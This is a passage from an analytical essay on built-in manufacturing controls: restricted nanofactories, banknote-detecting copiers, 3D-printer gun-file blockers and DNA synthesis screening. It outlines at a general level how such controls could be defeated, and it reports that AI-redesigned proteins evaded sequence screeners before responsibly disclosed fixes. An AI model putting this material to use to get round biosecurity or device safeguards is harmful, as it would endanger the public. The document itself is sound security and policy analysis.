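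Products that had passed an inspection could be cheap and plentiful. They would be made by limited assemblers, machines that could not copy themselves. Everything else would stay inside a sealed assembler lab, which could be tiny. A cubic micron, a cube one thousandth of a millimetre wide, has room for millions of components, so a few cubic microns would make a large laboratory. For a lab that size, a wall one centimetre thick would be like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate whatever was inside. A researcher in Texas could run experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine, and only information would leave the lab.

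But a tested weapon design is also information. The laboratory would keep its customers' work confidential, so regulators might not know the design existed. The design would be useless as long as every machine outside the laboratories made only approved products, but anyone who got hold of an unrestricted machine could build from designs already tested in the sealed laboratories. The scheme is therefore only as safe as the machines outside, which are the part that Phoenix and Treder worked out.

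### How the restricted factory would work

The proposed nanofactory is one fairly large, self-contained machine with all its fabricators fixed inside it. Each fabricator does the chemistry, adding a few atoms at a time to whatever it is building. It depends on the rest of the factory for power, raw material and instructions.

Fixing the fabricators in place also addressed "grey goo", the fear that tiny machines might escape and consume the natural world to make more of themselves. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing systems do not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate, and that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. The Foresight Institute's press release for the paper, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), compares a part pulled out of such a factory to a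 light bulb pulled out of its socket.

Phoenix later told Open Philanthropy in an interview (2014) that making grey goo would require someone to shrink a whole factory, make it mobile, and add a feedstock processor, a small computer and a system for gathering materials. The resulting machine would have no practical use. He and Drexler thought weapons were the greater danger, since they would be easier to build and more people would pay for them. Treder likewise said in Foresight Institute's *nanofactory design study prompts concern* that the people using the factories might run amok, though the factories themselves could not.

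The rest of the design is aimed at those people. Before building anything, the factory would check the design file for a digital signature, which the approving authority would compute from the file and a secret key. The factory would hold a matching public key that can only check signatures. If anyone altered a single bit of the file, the check would fail and the factory would build nothing, much as some photocopiers won't copy banknotes. People could still copy approved files as freely as they copy Linux, because a copy of a signed design is no more dangerous than the original.

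The factory would also stay connected to a central controller and shut down if the connection broke. Whoever ran the controller would have roughly the powers that a company has over an AI model running on its own computers. They could withdraw an approval after finding a flaw in a product, or notice that one household had ordered ten thousand small drones.

Another restriction would be to let people design new products only from ready-made blocks. The factory in Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) builds everything out of cubes 200 nanometres wide, each containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. A fabricator is about the size of one cube, and its working parts are much smaller. If designers can choose where the blocks go but not what is inside them, and none of the available blocks contains a fabricator, they can't make a fabricator. This would prevent them from using the factory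 to build an unrestricted one. They could still make a rifle, which is millions of times larger than a block, so the authority would also have to inspect finished designs.

Phoenix and Treder would have the authority approve products rather than vet users. This saves a great deal of work, since a bicycle design needs only one inspection however many people make it, and no official has to guess what a customer intends. But an approved product is available to everyone, including people who want to do harm with it. The authority would have to either refuse some products that nearly everyone could use safely, such as a drone that can carry a heavy load, or approve them and accept that they will occasionally be used in an attack.

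### Why everyone would get one

Phoenix and Treder wanted restricted nanofactories to be widely available, though a government might prefer to keep them in a few guarded plants. They wanted to avoid the black market that Phoenix had predicted in 2002, and they also thought unmet demand would lead others to start their own nanofactory projects. A country that could not get the benefits of nanofactories would have a reason to develop its own, and its version might have no restrictions.

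Supplying restricted nanofactories widely does more to reduce demand for unrestricted ones when the list of prohibited products is short. If the factory blocks only weapons that could kill large numbers of people, few customers have a reason to look elsewhere. If it also blocks recreational drugs, handguns and copies of patented products, the black market starts with millions of customers. Some of them would pay for an unrestricted factory, and the seller would have no way of knowing which buyers wanted it for something worse. But few governments would accept a list so short that every household could make heroin.

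Supplying the world would also take longer than the speed of copying suggests. Phoenix estimated that a large power station could power the production of about 12,000 eight-kilogram factories a day, and that the world's population could be supplied within a few months if the raw material was easy to produce. At his figure of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making one factory for every ten people would take about 1,600 terawatt-hours, or roughly 5% of the world's annual electricity generation. Making one for each person would take about half of a year's generation. People in poor countries with weak power grids could be the last to get factories, although relieving poverty was one of Phoenix's main reasons for distributing them.

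### One unrestricted factory

Suppose the controls fail once, and somebody has a factory that will build anything, including more factories. If every factory makes one copy of itself in time *T*, the number after time *t* is

*N* = 2^(*t*/*T*)

In 2002, Phoenix described a hypothetical machine that weighed about two pounds and could copy itself in about an hour. That speed has a basis in Drexler's technical work. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory Drexler outlined in 1992 would make about one kilogram of products an hour from a solution of small organic molecules.

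Building the copies also takes energy. The table uses 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, including cooling, which Phoenix gave as a probable upper limit.

| Time since the breach | Factories | Total mass | Power used during the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 32 | 29 kg | 3.6 megawatts |
| 10 hours | 1,024 | 0.9 tonnes | 116 megawatts |
| 13 hours | 8,192 | 7.4 tonnes | 0.9 gigawatts |
| 20 hours | 1 million | 950 tonnes | 119 gigawatts |
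| 24 hours | 16.8 million | 15,200 tonnes | 1,900 gigawatts |

In the thirteenth hour the factories would need the whole output of a large power station, and in the twenty-fourth about half of the world's electricity. If they ran on methanol fuel cells that were 40% efficient, they would use about 100 kilograms of methanol for every two-pound copy, or 1.7 million tonnes in the first day. Phoenix suggested in 2002 that a copy would need less than a dollar's worth of feedstock, but his later estimate allows for nearly $20 worth of electricity per kilogram.

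Better engineering would make little difference. A factory that used a tenth of the energy would reach the same power limit only about three hours later, because repeated doubling quickly overtakes any fixed saving.

A single hidden workshop would therefore grow slowly. If its wiring could spare 20 kilowatts, it could make one two-pound factory about every 11 hours, however many factories it already had. The number of factories could keep doubling only if the owner passed copies on to people with their own power and material. Illicit factories would then spread more like illegal drugs, through a distribution network, which police have ways to investigate.

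Millions of factories would be much easier to detect than a few. Somebody would notice a workshop drawing several megawatts, but 1,024 two-pound factories would fit in a van, and one factory running on 20 kilowatts could make nearly two kilograms of goods a day. That amount might do a great deal of harm if the goods were weapons too small to see. Limits on feedstock and power cap the number of factories but do little to prevent harm from the first few.

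Nanofactories would be easier to restrict if their fabricators needed a molecule that only a few plants could make, because inspectors could count deliveries of it, as they count uranium. Phoenix could not estimate what his factory's feedstock would cost, because that depended on a fabricator nobody had designed. Ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram. But Phoenix expected the feedstock to be a simple molecule, mostly carbon and hydrogen, and he pointed out that a nanofactory might build compact chemical plants to produce it. An unrestricted factory, unlike a stock of plutonium, could then end its owner's main shortage.

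The time available for catching a breach depends on how fast a factory can copy itself, and little is certain about that. Phoenix's 2003 design weighs 9.4 kilograms and makes up to 4 kilograms of products in a cycle of about three hours. He called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible". The factory would need three or four cycles to copy itself, so there might be only four factories at the end of the first day, and it would take 12 days to reach 16.8 million. In the 2014 interview, his example was a factory that copies itself once a day, which would still lead to a billion factories in a month.

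### Whether the controls could be "virtually unbreakable"

Phoenix and Treder thought the built-in controls could be "virtually unbreakable". That is reasonable for the digital signatures, because with a long enough key, guessing the secret number that produces them would take longer than anyone has.

Attackers usually look for something easier to attack than the cipher. Matt Blaze defeated the Clipper chip's wiretapping feature by exploiting a 16-bit checksum, without breaking the chip's encryption. An attacker could defeat the restricted factory by stealing the authority's secret key or bribing an official to sign a weapon design. They could also look for a mistake in the software that checks the signatures, or get approval for several harmless products that fit together into a harmful one.

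An owner could also take the machine apart at home, with as much time and privacy as the attack needs. A manufacturer could fill the casing with tiny sensors and have the fabricators destroy themselves if anyone opened it, which might make the machine much harder to open safely than any device on sale today. But an attacker needs only one working fabricator, and Phoenix's design contains about 2 × 10¹⁷, counting spares. Foresight compares a removed fabricator to a light bulb without a socket, but it would stay inert only until somebody found something else that could run it.

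According to Phoenix, going from one fabricator to a full factory would take about 60 intermediate machines, each roughly twice as large as the last, and at least 40 days even if every design worked the first time. A thief would also need some way to power and instruct a device smaller than a bacterium. The instructions would be easier to obtain. Phoenix thought the design file for the whole factory might be about 100 gigabytes, and at most a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

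The number of factories makes perfection more important. Suppose there are *n* factories, and each has a probability *p* that someone defeats its controls in a given year. If these attempts are independent, the probability of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of a billion factories has a one-in-a-billion chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require a chance of about one in 100 billion for each factory. These figures assume that breaches are independent, but in practice they would not be, because a trick that works on one machine usually works on every machine of the same model. Most years would bring no new trick, so a breach would be less likely in a typical year, but it would affect many more factories when it happened.

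Phoenix used the same formula in his engineering study to work out how often background radiation would disable a factory. He added about 60% to the mass of the fabricators so that spares could take over from any that radiation damaged. Such redundancy doesn't work for security, because however many factories stay intact, they can't make up for one whose owner can build whatever he likes.

The permanent link offers some protection even after a breach, because a factory that lost contact with the controller would raise suspicion, and the controller could have a record of where it had been. But factories would also go offline because of storms, power cuts and people moving house. If there were a billion factories and one in a thousand was offline at any moment, inspectors would have a million to investigate and would have to find the right one before it had made many copies. A careful attacker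 would leave the link running and take only some of the fabricators, so that the factory stayed online.

It may be fair to call the controls on a single factory "virtually unbreakable", but hardly those on a billion factories over several decades. The controls could still be worth having if they kept the number of breaches small and gave the authorities days or weeks to respond to each.

### Who would run the controller

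Whoever ran the controller would decide what everyone could make. They could also switch off every factory at once, and so could anyone who jammed the network. In a country that made most of its goods in nanofactories, a week-long outage would be a national emergency. Local stockpiles or a delay before shutdown would help, but an attacker could use a factory for as long as it kept working without its link.

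Phoenix's own theory of institutions counts against giving this job to one body, because he had argued that a single organisation cannot follow the ethics of guardians, traders and free sharers at once. The controller would have to screen designs for weapons (guardian work), probably collect royalties for inventors (commerce), and let people give designs away (free sharing). A body that earned money from royalties would be tempted to delay free designs that competed with paid ones, and a security agency would be tempted to keep copies of everyone's orders.

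One agency could check designs against the list of weapons, another could handle payment, and the factory could require signatures from agencies in several countries before it built anything new. An attacker would then have to steal several keys, and no single government could approve a weapon for itself. But each additional signature would slow approval and let another government block a product. If contraceptives or encrypted telephones needed approval from every major power, many people would soon want an unrestricted factory for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons.

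*Unbounding the Future* recognizes part of this problem. It warns that a sensible policy must weigh private abuse of the technology against abuse by governments, and remarks that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched", but it offers no mechanism for watching them. Foresight's later idea of a governing body with three branches at least separates the roles, but somebody must still have the power to turn the factories off.

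### A second factory without the controls

Whoever builds a nanofactory first can install restrictions in it and all its copies, but a second group that develops the technology independently doesn't have to. Restricting nanofactories therefore requires either a large head start or an agreement among everyone able to build one.

Phoenix's engineering work suggests that the head start could be short. He believed that everything in a nanofactory except the fabricator was within reach of 2003 engineering, and he published his design in an open journal. A second group could design its factory before it had a working fabricator, and once it had one, might need only weeks or months to build a full-size factory. In that case, almost all of the first group's lead would be knowing how to make a fabricator, and everyone else would know from the first factory that it was possible.

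Supplying restricted nanofactories widely would remove some motives for a second project to develop one. A company would find it hard to raise money to develop a machine that every household already had. Governments are less likely to be satisfied, because whoever controlled the factories from another country could switch off their industry in a dispute. Europe and China each built their own satellite navigation system partly to avoid depending on the American one, a much smaller dependence than this one. Armed forces would also want to make the products that the factory was designed not to build.

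The 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler concedes much of this. It treats dangerous nanotechnology as mainly a matter of military rivalry and arms control, on which a lock on a household appliance has little bearing. *Unbounding the Future* is more pessimistic. It says it is wise to assume that someone will eventually escape regulation and use molecular manufacturing for new weapons. It presents regulation mainly as a way to buy time for building defences, which Drexler had called active shields in *Engines of Creation*. The hoped-for delay was several decades, or "perhaps a few years of help from smart machines".

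### What laboratories can do in 2026

No one has built a fabricator. The closest work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that gets money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. It practises mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by moving molecules into exact positions.

The company's main instrument is a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope. The standard version moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures the tiny current across the gap. The needle is a poor chemical tool because researchers seldom know how the atoms at its tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement. They stood tall molecules on one silicon surface and moved a flat-topped silicon chip above them, so that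 each molecule served as a needle and produced an image of the chip.

The same molecule can react with the chip. It has a rigid cage of atoms, three legs that attach to the surface, and a head made of two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a protective cap. The researchers removed the cap with a voltage, lined the molecule up with one hydrogen atom on the chip, set the voltage to zero and pushed the two together. In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule removed only that hydrogen atom.

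Cowie and colleagues used the same molecules to place carbon on silicon in May 2026. They stripped two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive spots. They then brought an uncapped molecule towards the spots, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer on each attempt, until its two-carbon head bonded to the silicon. When they drew the chip back, the bond between the head and the cage broke, and the two carbon atoms stayed on the chip. They then repeated the process with a fresh molecule.

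The researchers placed the first pair of carbon atoms correctly in 93% of attempts. They placed a second pair beside it 97% of the time, then lengthened one pair into a chain of four atoms 92% of the time and the other 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. The longest chain they made had four atoms.

A fabricator would have to be far more reliable. At 93% per step, a sequence of ten steps has only an even chance of success. A solid diamond block of the size in Phoenix's design has about 1.4 billion atoms. Unless it could correct its mistakes, a fabricator that placed two atoms at a time would have to fail no more than about once in a billion steps to have an even chance of finishing the block perfectly. It would also have to place about 130,000 atoms a second to finish in three hours, whereas Cowie and colleagues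 stopped to take an image after every approach.

Changing the molecule can make the process much more reliable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports that the original molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts on bare silicon, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team replaced the germanium atom in the molecule's cage with carbon and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature liquid nitrogen can maintain. However, 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 2%. The researchers could also go back for a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface, a simple kind of error correction.

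These results bear on an old dispute over whether molecular assemblers could work. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could not, because their "fingers" would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that a machine could position reactive molecules without gripping each atom. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 overview on a website about cryonics, argues that the experiments support Drexler. That seems right for the few reactions CBN has tried, in which the tool does let go of its carbon and redesigning the tool changes which bond breaks.

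The same overview lists what is still missing, including ways to reload used tools, a larger set of reactions, automation and three-dimensional products. It also raises the question of whether anyone can repeat the results independently. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote the papers, have worked towards nanofactories for more than twenty years, so confirmation from a laboratory with no stake in the idea would matter a lot. The definition of atomically precise manufacturing that Open Philanthropy uses excludes scanning tunnelling microscopes, because they can't be programmed to make objects large enough to see. Merkle's design for a fabricator contains perhaps half a billion atoms, about 28 million times as many as the 18 carbon atoms in CBN's largest pattern.

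Even so, the experiments reveal a gap in Phoenix and Treder's plan. CBN places single atoms using equipment with parts vastly larger than atoms. Barrera and colleagues made their chips by etching silicon into pyramids about 200 micrometres tall, then heating them to 1,200 °C until the tops formed flat, clean crystal. Someone with a restricted nanofactory could use large, approved blocks to make excellent microscopes like these, then use the microscopes to develop an unrestricted fabricator. To prevent that, the authority would have to refuse to approve ordinary scientific instruments or check who was ordering them, and the plan was meant to avoid checking customers.

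## Copiers and 3D printers with built-in refusals

Many photocopiers and image-editing programs refuse to reproduce banknotes, and in 2026 New York and California passed laws that may eventually make 3D printers refuse to produce gun parts. These are the closest existing technologies to the nanofactory that builds only signed designs, but a copier will copy anything it doesn't recognise as money, so this kind of restriction depends on how well the machine recognises what it should refuse.

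### How copiers recognise money

By the early 1990s, colour copiers were good enough to worry central banks. Currency News reports that the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on copiers and scanners to propose solutions. One solution was a pattern of small rings that many countries now print on their notes. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a colour copier that would not copy banknotes.

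The study group grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which introduced a further safeguard for personal computers. The system detects a digital watermark, a faint signal in a note's artwork that software can find but people don't notice. According to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), the central banks gave the code to the imaging industry for free, and it first appeared in Adobe Photoshop in October 2003. The Federal Reserve would not say how many companies were using it, because of confidentiality agreements. No law required companies to use it. The group describes adoption as voluntary and says the technology cannot track what anyone does with a computer.

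The central banks had several advantages. They had to persuade only the few companies that made most of the world's copiers, printers and image-editing software, and those companies lost hardly any customers by blocking copies of money. The banks also design the notes, so they could put the same mark on each new note and machines already in offices would recognise it. Counterfeiters can't change the design much, because a fake is worth something only if it looks like a real note.

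It is much less clear how much counterfeiting this prevented. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, attributed about 60% of the fake money recovered in the United States in fiscal 2013 to inkjet and laser printers, up from under 1% in the mid-1990s. Digital counterfeiting became the main kind in the country even though the detection system was in use for much of that time. It might have grown faster without the system, but nobody can count the people who tried to copy a note, saw an error message and gave up.

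Counterfeits are nonetheless rare. The European Central Bank found about 18 for every million genuine euro notes in 2024. Holograms, raised printing and alert shopkeepers explain some of this, and probably most of it. Partial success is also good enough for banknotes, because a fake €50 note usually costs somebody only €50. The central banks' own *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* describes society's overall losses from counterfeiting as generally limited.

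### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, posted the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Within days the State Department told the group to take down ten files, including the Liberator's, while officials decided whether posting them amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence. The department relied on the same export rules it had once applied to encryption software. Defense Distributed complied, but it told *Forbes* that people had already downloaded the pistol files about 100,000 times in two days. Copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites that the department had no power over.

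The department took two years to decide that it did control some of the files. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one against letting the group post files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that anything posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever", even if the government later won. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The argument was sound for designs that the group had not yet published, but the Liberator had been published three years earlier.

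The government settled in June 2018, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued to stop the settlement. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked online publication on 31 July, a day before the planned launch. But Defense Distributed had put files online a few days early. Wilson then began selling copies of the files to customers in the United States, which the court's order still allowed.

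In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's less strict export rules, but made an exception for gun files. Posting a file online requires a licence if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool could use it, with little further work, to make a firearm or its frame. The rule took effect in 2021, after more litigation. It does not cover books or ordinary drawings, so it distinguishes code that people read from instructions that a machine carries out, much as Daniel Bernstein's encryption case did.

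Gun files have remained more restricted than encryption code, probably because few businesses lose money when posting a pistol file is illegal. The restrictions still haven't made the files scarce. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, notes that designs are available online.

States have also taken action against people who distribute gun designs. In February 2026 California's attorney general sued CTRLPew, a Florida company that links to such designs, and the company countersued on free-speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). New York has made it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences, according to Barros Farrar in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. She notes that the Supreme Court upheld federal rules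 on gun-making kits in 2025 without having to decide whether instructions for making a gun are speech.

### What New York and California require

Lieb reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The Justice Department's figures don't separate printed guns from those made from kits or with ordinary tools. Seventeen states ban printed guns or require serial numbers on them. In May 2026, New York became the first state to pass a law aimed at the printers themselves, and California followed on 26 September.

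Neither law has yet forced anyone to change a printer. Each depends on experts first finding that blocking is feasible.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether blocking is feasible | A working group that state agencies convene | The state's Department of Justice, relying on a standard from ASTM International |
| What printers must refuse | Firearms, unfinished frames, major components and machine-gun converters | Firearms and machine-gun converters |
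| When the sales ban starts | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues its requirements |
| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths whom the attorney general has approved | Printers used only for entertainment props |
| If blocking is not feasible | The state need not issue rules until the group changes its mind | If ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking |

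New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives the working group 90 days to convene and a year to make recommendations, and officials then have nine months to write the rules. After a final year of notice, the ban would start in about mid-2029. The law also covers machines that cut a shape out of a block of material, so it could apply to computer-controlled mills and lathes in ordinary workshops.

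California's timetable depends on ASTM, a private body that writes technical standards for industry. Once the state decides that an ASTM standard shows that blocking is feasible, it has up to two years to issue its own requirements. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) records both the final text of the bill and an earlier version. The earlier version would have banned printers without blockers from December 2029, whatever ASTM did, and made it a crime to disable a blocker with intent to make guns. Legislators dropped both provisions before the final vote.

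In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible and predicts that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard, leaving the law "effectively neutered". The law may prove ineffective, but a standard need not require perfect detection. ASTM could set a modest test, such as recognising the most common gun files in their original form, and the state would then have to decide whether that was good enough.

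### Why a gun part is harder to recognise than a banknote

ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reports that Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, supports New York's law and compares it to the way commercial printers won't print US currency. But detecting currency is much easier than detecting gun designs. Central banks put a mark on banknotes for copiers to detect, and holiday photographs almost never contain it. People who design guns have no reason to mark their files.

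A printer would have to compare shapes instead. In the likeliest design, software would measure how much a file differs from each entry in a library of gun parts, and refuse to print if

*d*(*x*, *g*) < *t*

where *x* is the user's file, *g* is the closest match in the library, *d* is the difference between them, and *t* is the threshold that the maker has chosen. A high threshold catches more altered gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects, while a low one does the reverse. No threshold avoids both errors if some harmless objects look more like library parts than some altered gun parts do.

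This is likely to happen because a part's purpose depends on more than its shape, such as what it will be attached to. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that some pipes might look like gun parts and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that converts a rifle into a machine gun. Differently shaped parts can also do the same job. Unlike a forger, who has to match a real banknote's appearance, a gun designer can change a part's appearance and still have a working gun. Companies that make DNA to order face a related problem when they try to judge what a sequence will do.

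Even a low error rate would matter because nearly everything people print is harmless. Suppose the world's 3 million or so 3D printers each make 100 objects a year, and one object in 10,000 is a gun part. A blocker that catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly refuses 1% of everything else would stop about 30,000 gun parts and 3 million harmless objects. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could wrongly refuse only about one harmless object in 10,000. Owners would soon want to get rid of a blocker that gave a hundred false alarms for every real one.

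Vendors are more confident. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". He has a product to sell, but matching an unaltered file from a known library does seem quite feasible. Stevenson's claim that detection can never work holds only when people alter their designs.

Supporters, as Barros Farrar describes them, are betting that the extra effort will discourage most would-be gun makers. Bragg says some young people his office dealt with had gone from watching video-game clips on YouTube to watching instructions for printing a gun. A plain refusal might well stop a curious teenager.

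An altered file is as easy to copy as the original, which weakens the friction argument. Once one skilled designer has altered a file, the teenager can download it, so friction would last only while the library kept up with new designs. New York's law lets the state keep adding files to its library, including scans of guns that police have seized. The state must also keep the library from leaking, since it would be a large, well-organised collection of gun files.

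Printers could keep up with new designs most easily by sending every file to a central server for checking, but Mir objects that this would expose people's private and commercial designs. A library stored on the printer would protect privacy better, though it would go out of date if the printer's owner stopped installing updates.

### Printers that owners can change

A blocker also has to stay in place after the sale. Many 3D printers run open-source firmware, which is publicly available control software that owners may modify or replace. The earlier California bill described two places for the check. The first was the firmware, which would examine the printing instructions as they arrived. Those instructions are mostly nozzle movements, so the firmware would have to determine what shape they would produce. The second was the program that turns a shape into those instructions, and the printer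 would then accept files only from that program.

A 3D printer's blocker is secure only if owners can't change the software, but the open-source approach is meant to let them change it. The Software Freedom Conservancy and several hackerspaces (shared community workshops) opposed the California bill, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047*. A critic quoted in Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* objected more broadly: "We prosecute people who make illegal things, not people who own tools."

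Supporters of California's law answer that it focuses on future sales of consumer printers and that industry and academic experts will help write the requirements. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* says the bill was meant to minimise disruption to legitimate uses. Dropping the crime of disabling a blocker should also reassure hobbyists. It removes one deterrent for people who want to print guns, though making a gun illegally remains a crime.

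Limiting the law to new sales leaves out the printers people already own and does little about homemade ones. A basic 3D printer consists of motors, a heated nozzle, a frame and a circuit board, and hobbyists have built them from public plans since the 2000s. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, designed its printers to make many of their own plastic parts, so one owner could print parts for a friend's machine. The friend still has to buy the motors and electronics, but ordinary shops sell those for many other uses.

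The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' efforts, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that the technology is "not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere. He called the legislation more of a political statement than anything else.

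## Synthetic DNA: public sequences, screened orders

Companies that make DNA to order already do a small part of what a nanofactory is meant to do. A customer sends a file listing a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical units of DNA, and the company's machines assemble molecules to match it. Cells use these sequences as instructions for making proteins, so a laboratory might order the gene for insulin and have bacteria produce the insulin. A DNA synthesiser is the closest thing to programmable molecular manufacturing that anyone can buy, though it makes only one family of molecules and relies on living cells to make the proteins.

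Public databases hold the sequences of many viruses, including some dangerous ones, and nobody can withdraw those sequences now. Turning a sequence into DNA takes a specialised machine and chemicals, and most laboratories order the DNA from a supplier instead. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call synthesis a "key choke point" for this reason.

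### From a published sequence to a virus

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, reported making infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and purchased DNA, without a sample of the virus. In January 2018 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta published a similar result for horsepox, whose genome is nearly 30 times as long. Horsepox isn't known to harm people, and the team wanted to use it in a smallpox vaccine. But horsepox is related to smallpox and may have died out in nature.

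Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold samples of smallpox. Guarding those samples offers less protection if someone can make the virus from its genetic sequence. But both teams that made viruses from synthetic DNA were expert virologists, so their results do not show that a novice could have done it with the same DNA. The Nth Country Experiment left a similar doubt because the physicists who designed its bomb were unusually able.

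Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but weighing DNA would be of little use because a virus multiplies once it infects a host, so even a tiny quantity matters. Anyone who wants to control synthetic DNA has to look at the sequence and who wants it.

### Checking the order and the customer

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to the poliovirus result. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene synthesis companies used it voluntarily. Most companies now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to make two checks, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

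One check uses software to compare the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The other confirms that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible reason to want the DNA. The US health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, also asks suppliers and customers to keep records when a sequence of concern changes hands.

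Checking only the designs, as Phoenix and Treder proposed for nanofactories, would not work well for DNA, because vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences that a poisoner would. A DNA company therefore need not refuse every order that matches the list. It can ask what the DNA is for and call the university where the customer claims to work. These checks are not available to a 3D printer that wrongly flags a wall hanger as a gun part. DNA companies also deal mainly with laboratories, which are fewer and easier to identify than people who own printers.

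The consortium cannot make companies join. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites a 2017 estimate that consortium members had about 80% of synthesis capacity. Companies outside the consortium may or may not screen orders, and those that skip screening save money.

Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) lists a further goal, "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping bad actors unsure of which suppliers might let an order through. That uncertainty makes partial coverage much more valuable. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, somebody who chose a supplier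 at random would face a 72% chance of discovery, while somebody who knew which suppliers did not screen would face almost none.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Checking orders against a list works only if the software can recognise the listed items. AI programs can now redesign a protein so that its sequence changes considerably while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays much the same. Software that screens for known sequences could miss the new version, just as blocking software on a 3D printer could miss a gun part with an unfamiliar shape.

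A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural proteins well, but thousands of the altered versions got through.

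The researchers told the software's makers about the flaw and worked with them on a fix before publishing, as computer security researchers do. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that looked most likely to still work. The team also kept some of its data and code out of the paper, since information can be restricted only before its release. Researchers who want this material have to apply to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who has a good reason.

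The team did not make any of these proteins. It used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work, so the 97% describes untested designs, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have been harmful. The test also covered only single proteins. A toxin can poison people, but it can't spread from person to person like a virus.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated programs on the harder task of recognising altered proteins from short stretches of DNA. Two did so reliably without further changes, exceeding what American rules required at the time. Newer versions of the other two performed better than before. Horvitz still thought it urgent to develop other screening methods, because the design tools keep improving.

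The hardest case is a harmful protein that resembles nothing on the list. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. The customer check does not depend on recognising the sequence, so it should matter more as designs become less like natural proteins.

Google DeepMind has tried marking the designs instead. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that hides a watermark in AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. A supplier that found the mark would know which tool made the design. But a missing mark would prove little. Central banks could mark every new banknote, whereas natural proteins have no watermark, and neither would designs from a tool whose owner had removed the feature.

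### The law at the end of 2026

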